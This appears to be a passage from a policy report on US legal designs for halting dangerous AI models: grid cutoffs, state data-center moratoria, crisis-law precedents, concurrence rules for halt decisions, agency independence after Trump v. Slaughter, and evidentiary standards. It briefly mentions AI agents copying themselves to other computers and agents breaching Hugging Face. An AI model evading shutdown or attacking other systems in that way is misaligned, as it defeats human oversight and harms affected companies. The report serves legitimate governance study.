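Cutting the power would stop the training run if the site had no generators of its own. The model's weights would survive, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training progress. A ten-terabyte checkpoint takes about a quarter of an hour to copy over a 100-gigabit connection. The company could then resume training in Ohio if it had enough suitable chips there. Those chips would probably be in use, so the shutdown might delay the run by days or weeks while the company freed them. Cutting the power would also do little about AI agents that had already copied themselves to other computers.

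A sudden disconnection can endanger the grid too. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. An order to stop computing would be safer if it gave the company time to reduce its demand gradually, unless the model was doing serious harm in the meantime.

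### Bans on building

New York has the best-known restriction on data centers, but it does not shut down any that are already operating. In June 2026 the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain state permits for new data centers of at least 20 megawatts. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower executive order on July 14. The bill was still awaiting her decision on September 2, according to Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026).

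Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order suspends applications for discretionary state environmental permits to build or expand data centers of 50 megawatts or more. It does not affect local permits or applications that were already complete, and it exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

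Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a data center already under contract, Good Good Good reports. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Most of the restrictions in force are local. In August, Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) lists New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as likely to be the next states with statewide pauses.

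These moratoria respond mainly to worries about electricity bills, water and noise, so their popularity is weak evidence of support for a power to halt AI. They could slow AI a little by making large sites harder to build, but companies can build in another state and can often replace the chips in an existing building with faster ones.

### Legal limits on a state halt

The first obstacle is that existing state laws were written for other purposes. Legislators gave utility commissions power over rates and reliable service, and a court would probably block a commission that used that power to regulate the risks of AI. A new state law that explicitly covered AI computation would avoid this problem but could face others.

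One legal limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. A state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A halt at data centers in Virginia would not discriminate if it treated every company alike. It would burden customers across the country, but preventing deaths is a weighty benefit. The Supreme Court has also been fairly tolerant of state laws with effects elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Virginia would have much more trouble defending an order to stop running a model everywhere.

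Congress could also override state halt laws, as some federal AI proposals would override parts of state AI law. Until it passes such a law, a president can challenge a state's halt order in court but cannot cancel it by executive order.

Companies might also claim that a halt takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. The claim would be clearest if the state commandeered a data center. It is less clear for a temporary halt, because courts weigh the financial loss, what the owner could reasonably expect and the reason for the restriction. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. That precedent supports New York's moratorium more than it would support a halt, because an idle data center loses value quickly as its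 chips age. A successful claim would normally require the state to pay compensation but leave the order in force.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two best-known state laws on frontier AI do not let any official stop a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its plan to pause training at a certain level of danger could therefore face a fine for continuing. But large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2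 percent of a year's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and comes into force in January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

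Both laws could still help a governor decide whether to declare an emergency. California's reports go to the office that coordinates the state's disaster response, so the governor might learn of a dangerous incident within a day. Texas has the equipment to disconnect a large data center but no comparable law requiring AI developers to report such incidents to the state.

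## Laws prepared in advance compared with laws written during a crisis

Congress could also rely on existing law to halt AI development, although that law is weak, and write a better one when an emergency comes. It wrote major laws this way after the September 11 attacks, during the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The table compares those laws with a housing law that Congress passed shortly before officials needed it.

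| | PATRIOT Act (2001) | Bailout law (2008) | CARES Act (2020) | Housing and Economic Recovery Act (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 45 days after the attacks | 18 days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt | 67 days after the first known US case, 14 after the president declared a national emergency | 39 days before officials took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| Length and origin | About 130 pages, from a Justice Department draft and older proposals | Three pages from the Treasury, about 170 once Congress had finished | 335 pages, from a Senate Republican bill | About 260 pages, from years of work on a new regulator and a late Treasury request |
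| Hearings | At least three | At least two | None on the bill itself | Many on the regulator, one on the Treasury's request |
| Limits | 16 surveillance sections expire after four years | Some court review, and purchases end within two years | Treasury lending ends in December 2020, with new oversight bodies | Treasury's purchase power ends in December 2009 |
| Later corrections | Court review of some FBI demands in 2006, an end to bulk phone records in 2015 | Stricter pay limits in 2009, a lower spending cap in 2010 | More money and easier terms for small-business loans within ten weeks | Supreme Court ruling against the regulator's independence in 2021 |

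### How Congress wrote the three crisis laws

Much of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers of search and surveillance, predated the September 11 attacks. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) describes a forerunner bill that the Senate passed two days after the attacks. Senators received the text half an hour before a debate that lasted about thirty minutes, but nearly half of the bill's provisions had already passed the Senate a year and a half earlier.

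The main bill, the USA PATRIOT Act, moved almost as fast. The House Judiciary Committee's *Administration's Draft Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001) records a hearing on September 24, and Senate committees held others on September 25 and October 3. The Senate limited floor debate to four hours, and the two chambers skipped the usual conference to reconcile their versions. Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009) found that members barely had access to the final text before they voted. The Senate passed the bill 98–1 and the House passed it 357–66, according to JURIST's *History and Inception of the USA PATRIOT Act*.

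The most useful limit on the Patriot Act's surveillance powers was an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006) lists the sixteen surveillance sections that were due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress extended them twice, for a few weeks each time, then made fourteen permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009. Congress also gave courts a role in reviewing national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval.

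The deadline therefore made Congress reconsider the powers, but it could not compel the administration to explain how it had used them. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes the renewal debate as unfolding "in virtually complete darkness". Seven years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the government was using one of the renewed sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that practice in 2015.

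During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury proposed a three-page bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (2008), that would have let Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* put that sum at 5 percent of the country's annual output. Under section 8, as printed in Fox News' *RAW DATA*, Paulson's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". A law professor cited in ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits* said people could still have sued over constitutional violations, but not over a misuse of the statute.

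Congressional leaders negotiated a much longer bill. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *U.S. Bailout Plan Update* (2008), a law firm's memo to clients, reports that a draft came out on Sunday, September 28, and that the House was likely to vote the next day. The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate added tax breaks to win over opponents and passed a new version on October 1, which the House accepted two days later.

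Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* describes what the bargaining changed. Congress restored court review but barred most injunctions against the Treasury, so a company could probably win only after the damage was done. Congress also created oversight bodies that had no power to stop anything, and it gave Paulson more discretion than he had requested, letting him buy any financial instrument if he judged this necessary for market stability.

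Paulson soon used that discretion. By mid-October he had decided to buy shares in banks, and in November he abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets. In December the Treasury used the money to rescue carmakers, although Congress had just failed to pass a bill for that purpose. A law limited to mortgage assets would have prevented the carmaker rescue, but it would also have confined Paulson to a remedy he no longer believed in.

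The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion, mostly in payments, benefits and loans. Senate Republicans introduced their bill on March 19, 2020, and President Trump signed the final version eight days later. An early text would have let the Treasury conceal for six months which companies had borrowed from a $500 billion fund. Senate Democrats twice blocked the bill, and the enacted version required the Treasury to publish this information within 72 hours. Other problems appeared only after the Act took effect. For example, the money for small-business loans ran out in thirteen days, and Congress had to add more. The Act is a weaker guide to halt powers than the other two because most of it gave out money instead of restricting what people could do.

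### What officials did while Congress was working

In all three crises, officials used older powers before Congress passed new laws. The FAA grounded civilian aircraft on the morning of September 11. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, under a clause from 1932. HHS declared a public health emergency eight weeks before the CARES Act.

Comparing these pairs is fairer than comparing different crises, since both responses in each pair dealt with the same events. But the older powers were fast partly because officials did whatever those powers happened to allow. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG, although Posner and Vermeule thought even that was legally doubtful, but it could not supply the money for a general rescue.

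Congress also wrote these older powers during or just after crises. The 1932 clause was a response to the Great Depression. The housing law's new regulator came from years of debate, but Paulson asked for the power to buy the mortgage companies' securities only 17 days before the law passed, as their shares were collapsing. The Orderly Liquidation Authority was a response to the 2008 crisis. Legislators often prepare for the next emergency just after the last one, so the same law can be both a response to one crisis and advance preparation for another.

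A handful of famous cases cannot show which approach generally works better. All three crises produced a law, so the sample leaves out emergencies in which Congress argued and passed nothing. Standby powers that quietly prevented trouble, or were never needed, are also easy to overlook. The starting date for measuring how long a law took is partly a choice, as the two figures for the CARES Act show. The laws also differ in subject, party control of Congress and the president's popularity, any of which could explain why one was faster or better than another. A proper test would list every emergency and every dormant power over some period before comparing the results. The cases here can still disprove claims that something never happens and show how a law went wrong.

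### Three theories of emergency law

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) argues for a framework law that Congress would pass before the next terrorist attack. The president could act alone for a week, or two weeks if Congress was not in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, each extension would need a larger majority: 60 percent for two months, 70 percent for the next two and 80 percent from then on. Ackerman expects this to end emergencies without asking politicians to be brave in the first days of a panic, because a legislator could vote for the emergency twice and then oppose extending it further.

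The PATRIOT Act votes fit this expectation quite well. In October 2001, 84 percent of the House members who voted supported the law. In December 2005, the House approved its renewal by 251 votes to 174, or 59 percent, which would have failed at every step above a simple majority in Ackerman's rules. Members might have voted differently under those rules, and Ackerman designed them for detaining suspects, not for ordinary surveillance law. A government can also get around them by moving emergency measures into permanent law. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how France did this in 2017, just before its state of emergency ended.

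The bailout shows the danger of requiring a majority vote to keep a standby power in force after two weeks. If Paulson had started buying assets under such a power, a vote like the one on September 29 would have ended the program in the middle of the panic.

Requiring rising majorities to extend a halt makes more sense for a pause on the whole AI industry than for a halt on one dangerous model. Ackerman's emergency powers exist to reassure a frightened public, and that need fades. But a dangerous model may be just as dangerous after eight months, when 21 senators could block an extension. The cost of an industry-wide pause grows with time, and the reason for it may weaken.

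Posner and Vermeule doubt that Congress can do much better than it did in 2001 and 2008. They argue that before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a law whose benefits are uncertain. Once a crisis begins, legislators are too slow and know too little to manage it, so they hand broad power to the executive. Limits written earlier tend to fail because they depend on a later Congress to enforce them. The National Emergencies Act required each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Ackerman found that neither had done so by 2004.

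The bailout supports much of Posner and Vermeule's account, since Congress granted more discretion than the Treasury had sought. But Congress also rejected the first bill and rewrote the ban on court review, and Posner and Vermeule accept that it made substantial changes to the antiterrorism laws of 2001. The June order against Anthropic fits their account even better, because they predict that officials will first try creative readings of old statutes.

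However, their claim about limits is too broad. Michigan's 28-day limit on emergencies dated from 1976, and the state's supreme court enforced it against a governor in 2020. The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates also forced a vote. In both cases, the power ended unless legislators extended it, so the limit held even if they were too busy or timid to act. Under the National Emergencies Act, emergency powers continued unless legislators ended them, so the same inaction weakened the limit.

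In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) proposes a third approach. If an emergency requires officials to break the law, they should do so openly and then ask the public, directly or through its representatives, to approve or punish them. The risk of punishment would make officials hesitate, and courts would not have to stretch the law to fit what they did. Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic to keep their power.

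Abraham Lincoln came close to this model in the Civil War, when Congress ratified early measures that were illegal or legally doubtful. Recent officials have not followed it. After 2001, the Bush administration secretly defied a surveillance statute and maintained that it was acting lawfully. The Federal Reserve never said that it had exceeded its powers when it helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, as saying that it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

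Gross's approach would also be hard to use for an AI halt. A president who illegally moves troops needs only the troops to obey, but a halt normally requires the developer to shut down its own model. The developer has good reason to refuse an order that the government itself says is illegal, because its customers might sue if it complied.

### The case for waiting

A law written early can describe the wrong danger. Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, quotes the German jurist Carl Schmitt: "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated". Paulson could not anticipate them even during the emergency, and he changed his remedy within a month. An AI law drafted a few years ago might well have focused on chatbots that explain how to make weapons, and done little to stop hundreds of agents from breaking into another company.

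Technology can also make a law prepared in advance outdated, which can lead to the rushed legislation the law was meant to prevent. In 2007 the White House told Congress that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was out of date, because calls between two foreigners abroad now passed through American equipment and so needed a warrant. The ACLU's *Patriot Act Redux* (2007) calls this argument disingenuous, since the administration had not raised it in the years when Congress was already amending the statute. Congress changed the law about two weeks after the request, which left little time to check whether the White House was right.

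The third worry is that officials will use a power because they have it, though the existence of a power evidently matters less than who holds it and how frightened people are. In July 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked senators for the power to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, saying that if markets knew he had a bazooka, he would probably not have to use it. He used it less than eight weeks later, but the two companies' losses are enough to explain why. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 let the government detain people who would "probably" commit espionage or sabotage during a declared emergency, and no president used it before Congress repealed it in 1971. About thirty years later, President George W. Bush held an American citizen, Jose Padilla, in a military prison without any such statute.

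Congress could reduce these risks by requiring officials to update the law's definitions, as the Kill Switch draft does. But officials might not make the updates, and if they can redefine terms freely, they could use that freedom to expand their power. Narrow triggers help prevent misuse, but they make the law more likely to miss a danger nobody foresaw.

Governments could also keep a finished draft ready without enacting it. Nobody could abuse the power in the meantime, and legislators could adjust the text to the facts. But most of the time goes to steps other than drafting. Treasury officials had outlined a purchase of mortgage assets in an April 2008 memo called "Break the Glass", and Congress still needed 13 days to pass a law after it received the Treasury's proposal. The PATRIOT Act also shows the risk that legislators will pass old proposals in a crisis without examining them afresh.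 A draft would be safer if committees held hearings on it every year or two, so that members knew what was in it before they had to vote.

### Days for Congress, hours for AI

The 2026 incidents unfolded at least as fast as these laws passed. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents in four days, half the time the CARES Act took from introduction to signature. Lutnick imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within 18 days, the same time that passed between Lehman's bankruptcy and the bailout law.

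Congress would probably not match even those speeds. Posner and Vermeule note that both crises they discuss began with an event everyone could see, such as planes flying into buildings or famous banks collapsing. The breach killed nobody, and more than four months after its disclosure the two House bills were still pending. An alarming test result from an unfinished model would be even less visible. Training can last for months, so there would in theory be time to pass a law, but legislators would have to hurry because of a technical report about something that had not happened.

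A standby law could therefore cover the first weeks and leave longer measures to Congress. The Cato Institute has proposed that national emergencies lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves them. That would have been just enough time to pass the bailout law but less than half the time it took to pass the PATRIOT Act, although Congress should be able to vote on a single halt faster than it can write a whole statute. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days, the same time the PATRIOT Act took. After that, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce keep renewing a halt without a vote in Congress. Requiring a vote would add a check, but if members could not agree in time, the developer could switch a dangerous model back on.

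## Who should have to agree before a halt

Under both House bills, one cabinet secretary could order a halt without anyone else's agreement. Congress could add a concurrence requirement, a rule that two or more separate bodies must agree before the power is used. That would reduce the risk of mistaken or abusive halts but increase the risk that a dangerous model keeps running. The size of both effects depends on which bodies must agree and whether they are independent of each other in practice.

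### The candidates

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Hours | Depends on advisers | Directly to voters | Allies, donors and personal disputes with a company |
| Cabinet secretary | Hours | Can employ staff who test models all year | Through the president and Congress | The president can fire the secretary |
| Independent commission | Hours to days | Potentially the highest, since it can specialize | Votes on record, but shared among members | The president can probably now fire its members |
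| Congress | Days to months | Few technical staff | Directly to voters | Lobbyists and donors |
| Federal court | Hours to weeks | Depends on the evidence that each side brings | Written reasons and appeals | Low, because judges serve for life |
| Combination | As slow as the slowest member | Can draw on several staffs | Harder to know whom to blame | Low only if the members have no common boss |

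Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single decider in 1788, when he wrote that sharing executive power reduces "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" and tends to hide faults. The U.S. Supreme Court majority quoted these passages in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the president's power to fire officials. Hamilton had in mind the early states, most of which let the governor act only with a council's consent. One critic complained that this left governors too weak to act with "proper energy & vigour".

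If one official is to decide on an AI halt, a cabinet secretary is a better choice than the president. A department can keep its own evaluators, and judges can review its orders more fully because the Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies but not the president. The president could still fire a secretary who refused to sign an order, but would have to do so openly.

Congress is too slow to start a halt, and a court can act only when someone brings it a case. Both are better suited to deciding whether a halt should continue.

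### Consultation and consent

The Kill Switch draft requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, which means the Secretary must ask for their views but may ignore them. If the draft required their consent, the Secretary could not act if they refused. For example, if Homeland Security wanted to stop a model but the Commerce Department thought the alarming test was faulty, a consent rule would prevent the halt. Under a consultation rule, the halt would go ahead, and the public might never learn that Commerce had objected.

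Consultation is still worth requiring, because a phone call takes little time and may reveal that a hospital system depends on the model. Without giving anyone a veto, Congress could also require each adviser to answer in writing and the Secretary to respond to any objection. Both documents would go to the court that reviews the order, so the judge would know if the government's own experts had disagreed.

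### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three decision-makers judge every alarm independently. Each favors a halt in 10 percent of false alarms and opposes a halt in 10 percent of real emergencies. These error rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often officials would be wrong about AI.

If all three must agree, a false alarm leads to a halt only when all three are wrong. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But a real emergency leads to a halt only when all three are right. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the government misses 27.1 percent of real emergencies. If two of the three are enough, either kind of mistake requires at least two wrong votes, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

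The last two columns of this table apply these rates to 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real:

| Rule | False alarms that cause a halt | Real emergencies missed | Mistaken halts | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider alone | 10% | 10% | 95 | 5 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 257 | Fewer than 1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 27 | 1 or 2 |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1 | 14 |

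*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies the same trade-off in committees that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best when members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one and the average project breaks even. If most projects are bad, or bad ones are very costly, the committee may need to require more than a simple majority to accept one.

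The same reasoning applies to halts. In the example with 50 real emergencies, two of three is the best rule if missing an emergency does between about 2 and 171 times as much harm as a mistaken halt. Below that range, all three should have to agree, and above it, any one should be able to act. A missed emergency that kills thousands of people could easily do more than 171 times as much harm as a mistaken halt of a few days. It is less clear that the ratio would be that high if the mistaken halt lasted a year.

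Organizations already require more or fewer approvals depending on which error they fear more. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, point out that a new drug can fail at any of several FDA stages, while venture capital firms may let one enthusiastic partner back a proposal. The FDA's stages make it harder to release a dangerous product, so they are not a precedent for requiring many approvals for an AI halt, which would make it harder to stop one.

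### When the deciders share information or a boss

The low error rates in the table depend on the deciders erring independently. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem rests on the same assumption. Under the theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if voters err independently and each is right more often than not. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that this advantage can shrink or reverse when voters share sources or follow the same leader.

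In an AI emergency, all three deciders would probably read the same report from the Commerce Department's testing center. Suppose the report misleads all of them 8 percent of the time, and each decider is wrong 10 percent of the time overall, including those cases. Requiring all three to agree would then produce a halt in 8 percent of false alarms, instead of the 0.1 percent expected if their errors were independent, and would still miss about 14 percent of real emergencies. Requiring two of the three to agree would give the wrong result about 8.1 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 10 percent for one person deciding alone.

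Adding more deciders would not help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier proofs that when voters rely on a few imperfect sources, a larger group is no more reliable than those sources. Giving the deciders different evidence would be more useful. One could rely on the testing center, another on the intelligence agencies, and a third on outside evaluators with their own access to the model. It can also help if the deciders tend to err in opposite directions, as a security department and a commerce department might.

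A shared boss is a worse problem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that researchers often model dependence between voters by adding an "opinion leader" who influences every vote. A president who can fire all the deciders is an extreme case. If they all vote as the president wishes, three signatures are no more accurate than the president's judgment alone. Changing the Kill Switch draft to require the three officials' consent, rather than just consultation with them, would therefore do little good, because they all work for the president.

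If two of the three deciders follow the president and the third is independent, the president still decides everything under a two-of-three rule. If all three must agree, a mistaken halt requires both the president and the independent member to be wrong, which happens in 1 percent of false alarms, but the government misses 19 percent of real emergencies. A law meant to restrain the president should therefore require the independent body's consent rather than give it just one vote among several.

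### Whether an agency can still be independent

For ninety years Congress could try to create such a body by limiting the president's power to fire its members. For example, the law allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these causes.

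On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it. It also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics, since agencies outside the president's control often depend more on Congress. For this point it quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who was then a law professor and who dissented from the ruling as a justice.

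The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' concern that the ruling could affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose shutdown orders are a possible model for AI. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. Issuing a halt order would be such a use, so if a new AI commission can issue one, Congress probably cannot protect its members from being fired.

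The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued (Ballotpedia). The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls it a narrow ruling about the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.

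A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Congress could not easily get around this by giving the Federal Reserve a say in AI halts, because the Fed's expertise is in banking, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* already asked how much the Fed could change before losing its exemption. Even among the three approvals needed to take over a failing financial company, the Fed's is now probably the only one a president cannot secure by firing people.

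The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural checks instead. Congress could require a supermajority vote on a bipartisan commission, so that at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. But the president could fire the members from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC. If the law required a supermajority of serving members only, the remaining members could then approve a halt without anyone from the other party. If it required a supermajority of all seats, empty seats would have the same effect as votes against a halt. That would prevent some abuses, but a president who opposed halts could disable the power by firing enough members, and senators could do the same by refusing to confirm replacements.

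Federal judges are a more reliable check because the president cannot fire them. A special AI court of technical experts with fixed terms would be legally riskier, since the majority left open whether presidents can remove the judges of similar bodies, such as the Tax Court. Congress might also be able to protect an evaluator who only tests models and publishes the results from being fired, because the majority distinguished executive power from investigating and informing. But if a halt could not continue without the evaluator's approval, a court might well find that the evaluator was using executive power.

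### How Congress can take part

The president cannot fire members of Congress either, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how they can check an official's decision. Congress had let the Attorney General suspend deportations, subject to a veto by either chamber. In December 1975 the House used this veto against six people, including Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

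The Court held 7–2 that the legislative veto was unconstitutional. Because the veto changed people's legal rights, it was a form of legislation, so both chambers had to approve it and send it to the president. Neither the House nor the Senate could therefore cancel an AI halt alone. Both would have to pass the measure and send it to the president, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

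The Court also struck down the House's veto but left the Attorney General's power intact. If Congress attached a similar veto to an AI halt law, the courts could strike down the veto and leave the power to halt development in place. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to delegate authority "without the certain ability of being able to check its exercise".

Congress can avoid this with a time limit like Michigan's, under which a halt would expire unless Congress passed a law to extend it. Like Ackerman's rising majorities, this check suits an industry-wide pause better than a halt on one model. Legislators may give little attention to individual decisions, as the six deportation cases show.

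### A short halt by one official

A mistaken halt of a few days does much less harm than one of several months, and officials usually learn more during those days. Congress could therefore let one official start a short halt and require wider agreement to extend it.

Suppose any one of the same three independent deciders can start a short halt, but two must agree to extend it. If nobody's opinion changes, 27.1 percent of false alarms cause a short halt, but only 2.8 percent cause a long one. Officials stop the model at least briefly in 99.9 percent of real emergencies and keep it stopped in 97.2 percent. If only one named official could start a halt, only 10 percent of false alarms would cause a short halt, but that official would also miss 10 percent of real emergencies, and nobody else could correct the mistake.

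A law with this design might set the following schedule:

- **First 14 days:** Either the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Homeland Security can order a halt. The order must give reasons, and Congress must receive a copy within a day.
- **Next 90 days:** The halt ends unless the other secretary consents and a federal judge finds adequate evidence for it.
- **Later extensions:** Each further 90 days needs both approvals again, based on current evidence.
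- **Industry-wide pauses:** A pause covering every developer ends after 60 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it, perhaps with Ackerman's rising majorities.

Either of the two secretaries can start a halt, so one reluctant official cannot block it. The other secretary's consent adds knowledge but not much independence, so the judge's approval matters. The June order against Anthropic ended on its eighteenth day, and under this schedule it would have needed a judge's approval before then. The law would also need the FRONTIER Act's ban on repeat orders, because otherwise the two secretaries could take turns issuing new ones.

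Fourteen days may be too short to test a complicated model. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would give evaluators more time, but a developer wrongly halted for that long could lose many of its customers. A judge could instead approve an extension if officials showed which tests were under way and when they would finish.

The people who decide on an extension may also approve it too readily. If they restart a model and it causes a disaster, they will get the blame, whereas the harm from an unnecessary halt is harder to see. Making the halt expire by default helps a little, because to extend it someone has to sign a statement that it is still necessary.

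### Deadlock, blame and absence

The people deciding on a halt may fail to reach a decision. A body with an odd number of seats can still tie. The FTC had five seats when Trump returned to office, but its former chair's resignation left two Republicans and two Democrats. The law therefore needs to specify what happens if the deciders split or do not answer. An AI halt order should stay in force until its deadline and then lapse, but if the judge has the case and has not ruled, the halt could continue for another three days. Otherwise, a dangerous model might come back online because the court was too busy to rule in time.

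Shared decisions also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The majority in *Slaughter* repeated an earlier warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". Congress could require everyone who decides to record their vote and reasons by name, and require that these records be published once they would no longer help an attacker. The official who started the halt would remain clearly responsible for it. Still, voters cannot remove a judge, and few would remember which secretary had consented to an extension.

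An absent official can block a halt without meaning to. If each of three officials is reachable within two hours 95 percent of the time, all three are reachable only 86 percent of the time. If each has an equally reachable deputy, the chance of reaching someone for all three positions rises above 99 percent. This again assumes that each person's availability is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on government phones could cut off officials and deputies together, so the deputies should work elsewhere and have a separate way to communicate. The law should designate deputies by office, not by name, so that a resignation does not leave an official without a deputy.

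### What the formal models leave out

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members share the same goals, have equal ability and report only a yes or a no. Real officials would talk to each other, which could correct one person's mistake or spread it to everyone. Some might support a halt for reasons unrelated to safety, and multiplying error rates does not estimate how often that would happen.

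Officials would also adapt to the rule. An official who knows that two colleagues must also agree may read the evidence less carefully, or vote for a halt expecting someone else to block it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), an earlier paper by the same economists, notes that an organization's structure affects the errors its members make. If requiring three votes raised each official's chance of wrongly favoring a halt from 10 to 30 percent, the share of false alarms that led to a halt would rise from 0.1 to 2.7 percent, even if the officials voted independently.

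The arithmetic also leaves out delay. If three officials must all approve a halt, and their judgments don't change, they will approve the same halts whether they sit as a committee or review the evidence one after another. But if each needs six hours for the review, the committee can finish in six hours, while the chain takes eighteen. When AI agents are already attacking other computers, those twelve hours could matter more than a small improvement in accuracy, so officials who must agree should receive the evidence at the same time.

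## How much evidence should justify a halt

Every official who must agree to a halt needs to know how strong the evidence has to be. The U.S. Congress draft of the AI Kill Switch Act sets no such evidentiary standard for either the Secretary of Homeland Security or the judges who review an order.

### Four standards and two decisions

A halt law could use any of four standards that are common in US law:

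| Standard | What it requires | Where US law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Specific facts that would lead a sensible person to think the danger is real | Many emergency inspections and closures |
| Substantial evidence | Enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if another would not | Court review of formal agency decisions |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50 percent | Most civil lawsuits and formal agency hearings |
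| Clear and convincing | A high probability, which lawyers often put at about 75 percent | Confining someone to a psychiatric hospital |

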